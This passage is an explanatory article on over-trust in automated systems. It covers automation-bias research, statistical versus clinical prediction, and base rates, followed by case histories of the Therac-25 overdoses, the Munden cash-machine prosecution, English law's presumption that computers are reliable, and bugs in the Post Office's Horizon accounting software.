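# Misplaced trust in automated systems: cases from workplaces, courts and public agencies

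## What over-trusting a machine means, and how it was first measured

Misplaced trust in automated systems occurs when a person or institution treats software output as fact and the output is wrong. Since the 1980s, such trust has led employers to dismiss staff, public agencies to bill people for money they did not owe, and courts to convict people of thefts that never took place. The British Post Office, for example, prosecuted people who ran its branches using data from Horizon, an accounting program that could report losses that had not occurred. Psychologists and engineers were studying the problem, mainly in aircraft cockpits, before most of these cases came to light, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

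An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about a person. It may apply a fixed rule, a statistical model or AI. A decision aid is software whose output a person weighs with other evidence before deciding. The same program can be either, depending on how an office uses it. For example, a program that produces fraud scores is a decision aid if a caseworker reviews the file before deciding, but an automated decision system if staff demand repayment from everyone with a high score.

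Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for evidence because a machine is in use. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the second tendency as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. Many writers use the two terms almost interchangeably. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025), defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), defines it in much the same way. It helps to keep the terms separate because over-reliance is a behaviour,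 and automation bias, a habit of judgment, is only one of its possible causes. A clerk may also follow a wrong output because a manager has ordered it or because no other record exists, and in those cases training the clerk to be more sceptical would not help.

### Three ways for software to be wrong

A bug is a failure to carry out a correct rule. An accounting program has a bug if it should record each sale once but under some conditions records it twice. Bugs caused Horizon's phantom losses.

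In other cases the program does exactly what its owner asked, but the rule it follows is mistaken or unlawful. Suppose a statute lets claimants return a form late if they were ill, but an agency programs its computers to stop payment the day after the deadline. Every calculation will be correct, but the agency will break the law each time it cuts off a claimant who was ill.

A statistical model is different again, because its makers expect it to err some of the time. COMPAS, a program used in American criminal courts, produces a risk score, which is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to do something, in this case reoffend. Some people with high scores will never reoffend, even if the code contains no mistakes.

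Evidence that reveals one of these faults often won't reveal another. A bug may show up in an error log or in a transaction that someone reconstructs by hand. Testers could run the unlawful deadline rule ten thousand times without noticing a problem, but a lawyer who checked it against the statute might find the problem quickly. Testing a statistical model requires comparing many predictions with what later happened, because one wrong prediction proves very little. A single system can also have all of these faults at once, such as a fraud model that runs on corrupted records and is used to impose an unlawful penalty.

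### The case for trusting a formula

Refusing to trust software is not a safe default either, because on many questions about people a simple formula is at least as accurate as an expert.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made this case in 1954 in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared the clinical method, in which a professional considers the facts about a person and makes a forecast, with the statistical method, in which a clerk puts those facts into an equation or a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage in which Meehl counted the evidence. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as good as the clinician's or better. Nearly all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in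 training, and he thought it too early to generalize broadly.

The oldest study in the set, and the closest to the courts, is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 examination of the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how he took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Meehl gives figures for two of them. When they predicted success, they were right in 85% and 80% of cases, slightly better than the tally's 76%. When they predicted failure, they were right in only 30% and 51% of cases, against 69% for the tally. A wrong forecast of failure could keep a harmless person in prison. The psychiatrists had also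 left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while the tally covered everyone.

Later comparisons rarely favoured the experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had already reported that, of its 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% of forecasts right against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. Professional training and experience made little or no difference. Kuncel (2013) explains the experts' weaker results by saying that people gather information well but combine it into a decision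 less well than an equation does.

These findings don't justify trusting software in general. The researchers checked their formulas against known outcomes, which the buyer of a commercial system may never do. Nearly half the studies were close to a tie. The research also deals only with forecasts, so it has no bearing on whether an accounting program has correctly recorded yesterday's takings.

Meehl's material bears on the advice that software should inform a decision and a person should make it. One study in it, by Melton, had fourteen counsellors predict the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. Counsellors who forecast badly on their own rose to the level of the good ones when Melton let them use the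 statistical table. Grove and Meehl rejected the reply that a sensible professional uses both methods, arguing that someone must eventually combine the facts about a patient or prisoner, either by a formula or by judgment. The grades study is thin evidence on its own, and recent experiments on people working with AI have returned to the question.

### Too much trust and too little

If formulas are often good and sometimes badly wrong, it is sensible to trust them according to how good they are. In 1997 Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, an engineer, supplied the standard terms for failing to do this. Use is simply switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers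 automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. This last term gives designers and managers some of the responsibility, because an operator who relies too much on a system may be behaving as the job's design encourages.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, asked what lies behind misuse and disuse. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it, because people also respond to workload, lack of time and confidence in their own skill. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this level, and distrust is trust that falls below it. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise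 ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

Lee and See add two further properties of trust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a system can become much worse while its users' trust barely changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. A shopkeeper may have good reason to trust a till to add correctly but none to trust it to recover correctly from a power cut.

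People can also trust a machine too little after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this pattern algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including errors, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The effect depends on people seeing the errors, so users of an accounting program won't learn to distrust it if its mistakes look exactly like theft by an employee.

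### The flight-simulation experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured over-reliance by giving people the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights on a screen divided into four parts. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was very good but could fail, and that the map and gauges were always right.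 The aid worked correctly on 88 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

An omission error is a failure to notice something because the aid did not report it. On the six unprompted events, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, while the students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her own average implies 59%.) A commission error is obeying the aid when other evidence contradicts it. The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. There is no comparable figure for the students without an aid, because they received no prompts.

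Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. They gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but the total score is the wrong measure when a failure can lead to a crash or a conviction.

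The students did not think especially well of the aid. It announced events correctly 94% of the time, but their average guess was about 81%. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted the aid but still over-relied on it. According to Skitka's table of correlations, students who guessed that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, although her text states the opposite. The direction of cause is unclear, because students who kept checking the gauges would both catch more wrong prompts and remember more of them. Obeying wrong prompts correlated more strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports several explanations that Skitka offered: people save mental effort, work less hard when they share a job, and defer to a computer as they would to an authority.

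Professionals did not obviously do better than students working for course credit. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. Although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, almost all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

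Skitka also tested remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Students taught specifically about omission and commission errors obeyed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 of six against 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unprompted events. Simply telling students that they must verify each instruction did not reliably help.

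The students in these experiments had an infallible gauge to check the aid against, which most workplaces lack. A benefits officer or a magistrate can check the computer only against other fallible evidence, so it is harder to tell when deference is a mistake. The experiments also cannot separate students who never looked at the gauge from those who looked and believed the aid anyway. That difference would matter to anyone designing a remedy, because better evidence on the screen helps only people who are prepared to act on it.

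### Why an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the whole group examined. The base rate affects the number of false alarms more than most people expect.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

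| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 honest claimants who are flagged are false positives, meaning people flagged as having a property they do not have. The false positive rate is their share of all honest claimants, here 5%. The predictive value is the share of flagged claimants who are fraudulent, here 950 out of 5,900, or about 16%, so about 84% of the flags are false.

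In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of frauds caught and f the false positive rate, then:

predictive value = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same software and a base rate of 10%, the predictive value rises to about 68%. At the original 1%, the software would have to clear just over 99% of honest claims for half its flags to be right. A vendor could truthfully describe the same software as 95% accurate at either base rate. It would be a mistake to conclude that 95% of flagged claims are fraudulent, because the 95% is the share of fraudulent claims that get flagged.

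In this example, a flag raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which is a fair reason to open a file. If the agency instead bills everyone it flags, about five of every six bills go to someone who owes nothing.

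## Before 2000: a radiation machine, cash machines and a change in the law of evidence

Hospital staff who worked with the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, had no infallible gauge to check the computer against, unlike the students in Skitka's flight experiment. In at least four of the machine's accidents, the display showed too low a dose or none at all while the patient was receiving a massive overdose. The only sign of trouble was the patients' complaints of burning, and for months the staff and the manufacturer trusted the machine over the patients.

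### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what went wrong from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and counted six massive overdoses. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads over the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, but the overdoses in the table were concentrated on small areas.

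| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | None; AECL thought the suspected fault impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock |
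| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 in later tests | Software |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Software, after a week of checking hardware |

Both Tyler patients died of their injuries. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to the overdose.

The machine could treat patients in two ways. For shallow tumours it fired a beam of electrons, which magnets spread widely enough to be safe. For deeper ones it fired about a hundred times as much current at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, and a filter then weakened the X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. A third turntable position, with a mirror and a light, was for lining up the patient while the beam stayed off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing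 would weaken it before it reached the patient.

An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from running until a condition is met. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, added a computer to a design that hospitals had already used without one, and mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits still guarded the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out many of these devices, relying on software to make the same checks. According to Leveson and Turner, one programmer wrote that software over several years, building on code from an older machine, and produced very little documentation. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification.

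The Tyler overdoses came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The operator there had typed "x" for X-rays out of habit when she wanted "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other fields and started the treatment. Inside the computer, events ran as follows:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete and began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
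2. It looked for corrections only during the first part of those eight seconds.
3. If the operator made a correction after that and got back to the bottom of the screen before the time was up, this part of the program never registered the change.
4. Another part of the program did register it, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The machine then fired a beam set for X-rays with neither the target nor the filter in its path, while the screen showed the corrected prescription. The fault occurred only when the operator edited quickly, so it became more likely as operators gained experience.

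The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While the program waited for the operator to finish setting up, it ran the same routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. A second routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was one byte long and could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero. As Leveson and Turner explain, the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the position for lining up the patient, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL repaired this by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one.

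The Therac-20 had the editing bug too. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, eventually traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited prescriptions. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug that killed two people in Tyler was only a nuisance in Chicago. This is good evidence that removing the interlocks mattered more than any single flaw in the code.

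### Why nobody believed the patients

In Marietta, the first patient told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, the company's engineers told him that the machine could not. The patient eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm. The machine's printout function, which might have recorded her treatment, had been off at the time.

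AECL investigated the Hamilton accident but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part, and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet it admitted in a report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after certain dose faults and to install an independent check on the turntable. AECL did not install the check at that time, and instead of adding the full shutdown, it only reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment after a pause, from five to three.

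Its safety figure then misled the staff at Yakima. When a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip, they looked for other causes and even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL replied to their enquiry with two pages of technical reasons why its machine could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it knew about Hamilton and had received notice of a lawsuit from the Marietta patient. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement in safety.

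Leveson and Turner describe much the same response after the first Tyler accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist, recalled asking about other cases and being told that AECL knew of none. The engineers suggested an electric shock as the cause. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986. Four days later it burned another man's face and brain, and he died on 1 May. Hager and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the error at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

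Poor record-keeping can explain some of this, since AECL had no proper system for following up accident reports. Whatever the reason, each clinic had seen a single strange injury, and only the manufacturer could see that there were several.

The operators had their own reasons for carrying on after an error message. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the accidents, describes messages that consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that the machine often stopped, that staff would turn it back on, and that her training had led her to think an overdose virtually impossible. When it stopped on 21 March 1986 with the message "Malfunction 54", the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed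 the key to proceed, as she usually did, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient trying to get off the table, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

In her experience, every earlier stop had caused nothing worse than inconvenience, so pressing the key was reasonable. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, frequent false alarms had led to disuse of the warnings, and trusting the dose display was misuse. She could not have learned the true dose by being more sceptical, because the chambers that measured the beam could not handle such intense radiation and gave a low reading.

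AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter neither described the defect nor explained the danger, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective. After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and the advice stayed in force until August 1987. The final repairs included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and an independent sensor on the turntable. An FDA official had written that his division could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The new hardware made this less important because it would stop an overdose even if nobody had found the bug that caused it.

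Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. The Therac-25's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and AECL took that record as proof that it was safe. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many engineers were still overconfident in software, and that software now often controls the hardware backups as well.

### John Munden's bank account

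A bank customer who disputes a computer record has a harder case to prove than a patient with a radiation burn, because he may have no physical evidence. John Munden was a police constable at Bottisham, near Cambridge, with nineteen years' service. In September 1992 he returned from a holiday in Greece to find his account at the Halifax Building Society, a savings and mortgage lender, empty. *Phantom ATM withdrawals* (Moss and Anderson, 1994) puts the number of disputed cash-machine withdrawals at six.

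The Halifax told Munden that it was confident that its computer system was secure, so he must be mistaken or lying. When he persisted, it reported him to the police complaints authority for attempted fraud, and magistrates at Mildenhall convicted him of attempting to obtain money by deception. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, took up the case and asked colleagues for help.

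Munden's appeal was due to start at Bury Crown Court in November 1994, but the case did not end until 1996. The Halifax refused to let a defence expert examine its system, so the court would not admit any evidence from the computers. The prosecution could not proceed, and the court acquitted him.

Anderson was on Munden's side, so his account may favour him. Even by that account, the acquittal did not show who had taken the money or whether the Halifax's computers had gone wrong. The court objected to the prosecution relying on a system that the defence could not test. A bank may have good reasons for refusing an inspection, such as keeping its security arrangements secret, but its confidence in its computers is then very weak evidence against a customer.

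### Section 69 and the till roll

The Munden case took place under a law that looked strict about computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only if the party relying on it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been "operating properly" at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

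The protection this gave defendants depended on what counted as proof. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the evidence required would vary from case to case. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) explains that the case involved a simple computer that printed basic information on a till roll. The Lords held that a store detective could vouch for it, although she was not a computer expert.

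That is reasonable for a till, because a person who works with one every day would probably notice if it kept adding up wrongly, and a shop can compare its rolls with the cash and stock. But the Lords did not limit their approach to tills. James Christie, a former software developer and IT auditor whom Elkington quotes, argues that the judgment made section 69 "ineffective as a safeguard". If someone familiar with a machine's everyday use can vouch for it, the evidence will usually be that nobody has noticed anything wrong, and AECL could have found many people to say that about the Therac-25 despite its faults.

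In *DPP v McKeown*, a case about a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock, the Lords narrowed the section further. They held that section 69 dealt with whether a computer was working properly, and did not require the prosecution to show that its printout was likely to be true. The magistrates or jury would weigh that. A document could therefore satisfy section 69 and still be wrong, for example because someone had typed in a false figure.

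### The Law Commission's case for repeal

By 1997 section 69 was causing prosecutors trouble and giving defendants little protection. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal it without replacement. Marshall (2020) writes in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* that people increasingly saw such statutory formalities as cumbersome and hard to comply with. Parliament repealed the section through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000.

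The Commission expected an existing common-law rule to fill the gap. Courts already presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Commission explicitly included computers among those instruments. Under the resulting presumption of reliability, a court assumes a computer worked correctly unless someone produces evidence that it did not.

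There are good arguments for this change. Computers were producing more and more of the ordinary records that courts need, and few people dispute most of them. A prosecutor who wanted to use a phone bill would otherwise have to find a witness to testify that the phone company's computer was working properly, even if nobody doubted the bill. Section 69 also applied to "any proceedings", so it could hinder a defendant whose alibi relied on a computer record. The presumption is also rebuttable. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a party can show that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. The ministry, which was asking whether the presumption still suited modern prosecutions, also warned that a revived section 69 could cover everything from banks' accounting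 programs to text messages.

*The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) argues that the Law Commission based its recommendation on simple breath-testing devices, although many computer systems were already far more complex. Christie's Computer Weekly article, *Law Commission misrepresented experts when it changed rule on computer evidence*, goes further and accuses the Commission of repeatedly quoting judges' comments that had no evidence behind them. The article is a polemic, but it points to the weak step in the Commission's argument. It is reasonable to presume that a machine works if its failures are usually obvious, but the Commission needed evidence that this was true of software, and an analogy with mechanical instruments could not provide that evidence.

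### Faults that testing and experience can miss

Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues object to the presumption on technical grounds in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020). A program with a bug can give correct answers for years, give a wrong one without any visible sign when it meets a particular combination of inputs or events, and then go back to being correct. A worn mechanical part, by contrast, often gives some warning before it fails and may go on failing until someone replaces it.

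The counter in the Therac-25 shows how hard such a fault is to find. Suppose a tester leaves the turntable in the wrong position and presses "set" at random moments, and that every pass through the routine takes the same time. Each press has a 1 in 256 chance of landing on the zero, so the probability that n presses all miss it is:

(255/256)ⁿ

After 100 presses, there is still about a 68% chance that the tester has seen nothing wrong. He would need roughly 770 presses for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Unlike real testers, he already knows which button to press and where to leave the turntable. AECL's engineers did not know that they had to type quickly, and they learned nothing from a full day of testing at Tyler.

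This example supports the objection to the presumption, but it also counts against section 69. That section required evidence that the computer was operating properly, and a witness could have said so in good faith about a Therac-25 on almost any day of its working life. Ladkin and colleagues accept this, and think that neither section 69's requirement nor the Commission's presumption reflects how software behaves. So Parliament did not give up a sound protection when it repealed section 69. The section was in force throughout the 1990s, when some Post Office branches were using Capture, an earlier accounting program whose figures later came into dispute.

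Under section 69, the prosecution had to offer some evidence that the computer was working properly, even if only a store detective's testimony. Since the repeal, computers have been presumed reliable, and the defendant must first find a reason for doubt. The evidence is usually held by the computer's owner. AECL, for example, told its users that it would not give them the source code, and the Halifax kept the defence expert out. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* adds that a computer's failure may well not be obvious, and that rebutting the presumption is costly for defendants.

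Mason points out that a defendant should only have to cast some doubt on the system's reliability, not find the bug, since the presumption was never meant to shift the burden of proving the whole case. But in practice, he writes, defendants struggle to pay for experts, lawyers don't know what to ask for, and judges refuse requests for technical records because of the cost. Elkington therefore emphasises disclosure, the prosecution's duty to hand over material that might help the defence, more than restoring the old rule. Munden's acquittal gives her argument some support, because the case against him collapsed over access to the system, and nobody had to prove that the system was faulty. But disclosure helps only if the owner has kept records of the system's faults and is willing to look for them. The presumption gives an owner little incentive to do either, since a court will assume that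 the computer worked unless someone produces evidence that it didn't.

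## Horizon, 1999 to 2015: how accounting software produced debts and convictions

Fujitsu, the technology company that ran Horizon for the Post Office, kept records of Horizon's faults. Its support staff opened a ticket, called a Peak, for each incident, and described recurring problems in a Known Error Log. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run Post Office branches under contract, saw neither. Every month or so, Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted some subpostmasters for stealing it.

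*Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) is a good guide to the software. Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who heard a claim by serving and former subpostmasters against the Post Office, drew the appendix largely from reports by each side's computer expert.

### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

Horizon began as part of a scheme to pay welfare benefits by card. The scheme collapsed in 1999, and the Post Office and its contractor, which later became part of Fujitsu, reused the work to automate branches. Until then, most subpostmasters had kept their accounts on paper.

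If a customer paid £8.40 in cash for a book of stamps, Horizon made one entry reducing the branch's stock by £8.40 and another increasing its cash by the same amount. This is double-entry bookkeeping, in which the entries for each transaction must cancel out. Horizon applied the rule to everything a customer did in one visit, known as a basket. If the same customer also paid a £50 gas bill, the clerk had to take £58.40 before Horizon would record the basket. Horizon was then supposed to record either the whole basket or none of it.

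Double-entry bookkeeping is good at catching a half-recorded transaction, because the books no longer add up to zero. But it can miss a transaction that the computer records twice, because each copy adds up to zero.

At the end of each trading period, which lasted four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. For cash, the comparison was essentially:

expected cash = opening cash + cash taken in − cash paid out + deliveries − cash sent away

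shortfall = expected cash − cash counted

If Horizon recorded a £500 receipt that never happened, the expected cash rose by £500 and the branch appeared to be £500 short. The accounts would have shown the same shortfall if somebody had taken £500 from the drawer.

In the first version, now usually called Legacy Horizon, each branch stored its transactions on its own terminals. A program called Riposte, made by the company Escher, copied them to the other terminals in the branch and to data centres in Bootle and Wigan. A branch could keep selling stamps if its connection failed, because Riposte was supposed to copy the transactions to the data centres later. This was sensible when connections were poor and expensive, but it required Riposte to keep several copies of the accounts consistent.

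Horizon Online replaced the original Horizon system in 2010. The terminals no longer stored transactions, and a clerk could not complete a basket until a central database had acknowledged it. Fujitsu removed Riposte and replaced the branch software but kept many of the central programs. The change removed some faults and introduced others. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 problems across the two versions, some of which could not affect a branch's accounts.

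### Callendar Square: a transfer that arrived twice

The Callendar Square bug in Legacy Horizon was named after the branch in Falkirk, Scotland, where a subpostmaster reported it in 2005. It occurred when staff moved cash between stock units, the separate portions of a branch's cash and stock that might belong to different clerks.

The underlying fault was in Riposte, which sometimes failed to release the locks that stop two processes from changing the same data at once. Copying between terminals then stopped. Robert Worden, the Post Office's computer expert, testified that various things could go wrong while copying was stopped, including a transfer entering the receiving stock unit twice. This was presumably because a terminal with no record of the first acceptance kept offering the transfer.

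If a clerk moved £1,000 and Horizon recorded its arrival twice, the receiving stock unit would appear to be £1,000 short. The subpostmaster would see what looked like an ordinary shortfall, with nothing to connect it to a lock inside Riposte.

Fraser's appendix gives no total for the branches affected or the money involved. It quotes Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support specialist, who wrote in February 2006 that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". The Post Office argued that the problem ended that year. Fraser, relying partly on Worden's description of symptoms across the whole decade, found that its effects lasted from 2000 until Riposte went out of use in 2010.

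The Post Office also argued that Fujitsu's automatic reports caught the bug without subpostmasters having to call, and that it would correct their accounts. Fraser pointed to numerous support tickets that began with a subpostmaster's call. As far as he could tell, neither company had told any subpostmaster about the lock problem. Subpostmasters who did not know about it had no particular reason to ask whether it explained their shortfall.

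### The mismatch: a difference that vanished from the screen

The receipts and payments mismatch appeared in Horizon Online in 2010. Fujitsu's *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes* (2023), which date from autumn 2010 despite their later publication, describe how it happened:

1. When a user tried to close a trading period, Horizon found a difference between the expected and counted amounts. It asked whether to move the difference into a holding account called local suspense.
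2. If the user pressed "cancel", the terminal set the difference to zero in its own memory but wrote nothing to the central database.
3. The next screen let the user abandon the process, which did no harm, or try again.
4. If the user tried again, the new period opened with the difference still at zero.

The branch now appeared to balance, while the Post Office's central accounts still showed the difference. Horizon displayed no explicit warning, although a user who read the final balance report carefully might have noticed the problem. The fault generated an error code that only Fujitsu could see.

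The autumn notes put the damage at about 40 branches and a loss of about £20,000 overall. They include a paper by Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, who had found one difference of £30,611.16, another of £4,826, and several below £350. He had not yet worked out which were losses and which were gains. The later count was 62 branches, two of which the bug hit twice. (The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Branch Accounting Incidents*, a Post Office summary, gives 64 branches, perhaps because its author counted incidents.)

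Because most differences are losses, this bug would usually have hidden a shortfall, and Jenkins said that branches therefore had little incentive to report it. But a subpostmaster might begin a new month believing that the books balanced, then receive a demand for money that the terminal did not show as missing. A subpostmaster whose branch had a surplus could lose the chance to claim it. The bug could also make the figures on a subpostmaster's screen differ from those in the Post Office's accounts without either party realising.

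The Post Office later described the sequence of key presses as unusual. Fraser disagreed, because someone who saw an unexplained difference might well cancel and look again. One subpostmaster had reported a discrepancy of £109 on 13 September 2010. Fujitsu issued a fix that October, but *Receipts & Payments Issue* (Russell, 2011), an email by a Post Office service manager, shows that letters explaining the bug to the 62 branches were still on hold the following February, although lawyers had approved them.

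### Dalmellington: how £8,000 became £32,000

Some subpostmasters also run an outreach service, which might open for half a day a week in a village hall or a van. They draw its cash from their main branch. On 8 October 2015, the subpostmaster responsible for the Dalmellington outreach service in south-west Scotland sent it £8,000. Jenkins (2015), in *Duplicate Remittances*, sets out the steps that triggered the bug, all of which had to happen on one terminal on the same day:

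1. A user logged on and began a required task, such as declaring the previous day's cash, but did not finish it.
2. After 15 minutes without activity, the terminal locked. Another user then forced a log-out, or Horizon did so after a further 59 minutes.
3. The log-out failed to remove the unfinished task from the terminal's list of jobs in progress.
4. The next person to log on recorded a delivery of cash from the main branch as their first transaction.
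5. Horizon recorded the delivery, printed a receipt and asked the user to press Enter to finish. Because the old task was still on the list, the program treated the delivery as unfinished and recorded it again.

Each further press of Enter added another £8,000 and printed another receipt. Pressing "cancel" would have ended the loop. At Dalmellington the program repeated the delivery three times:

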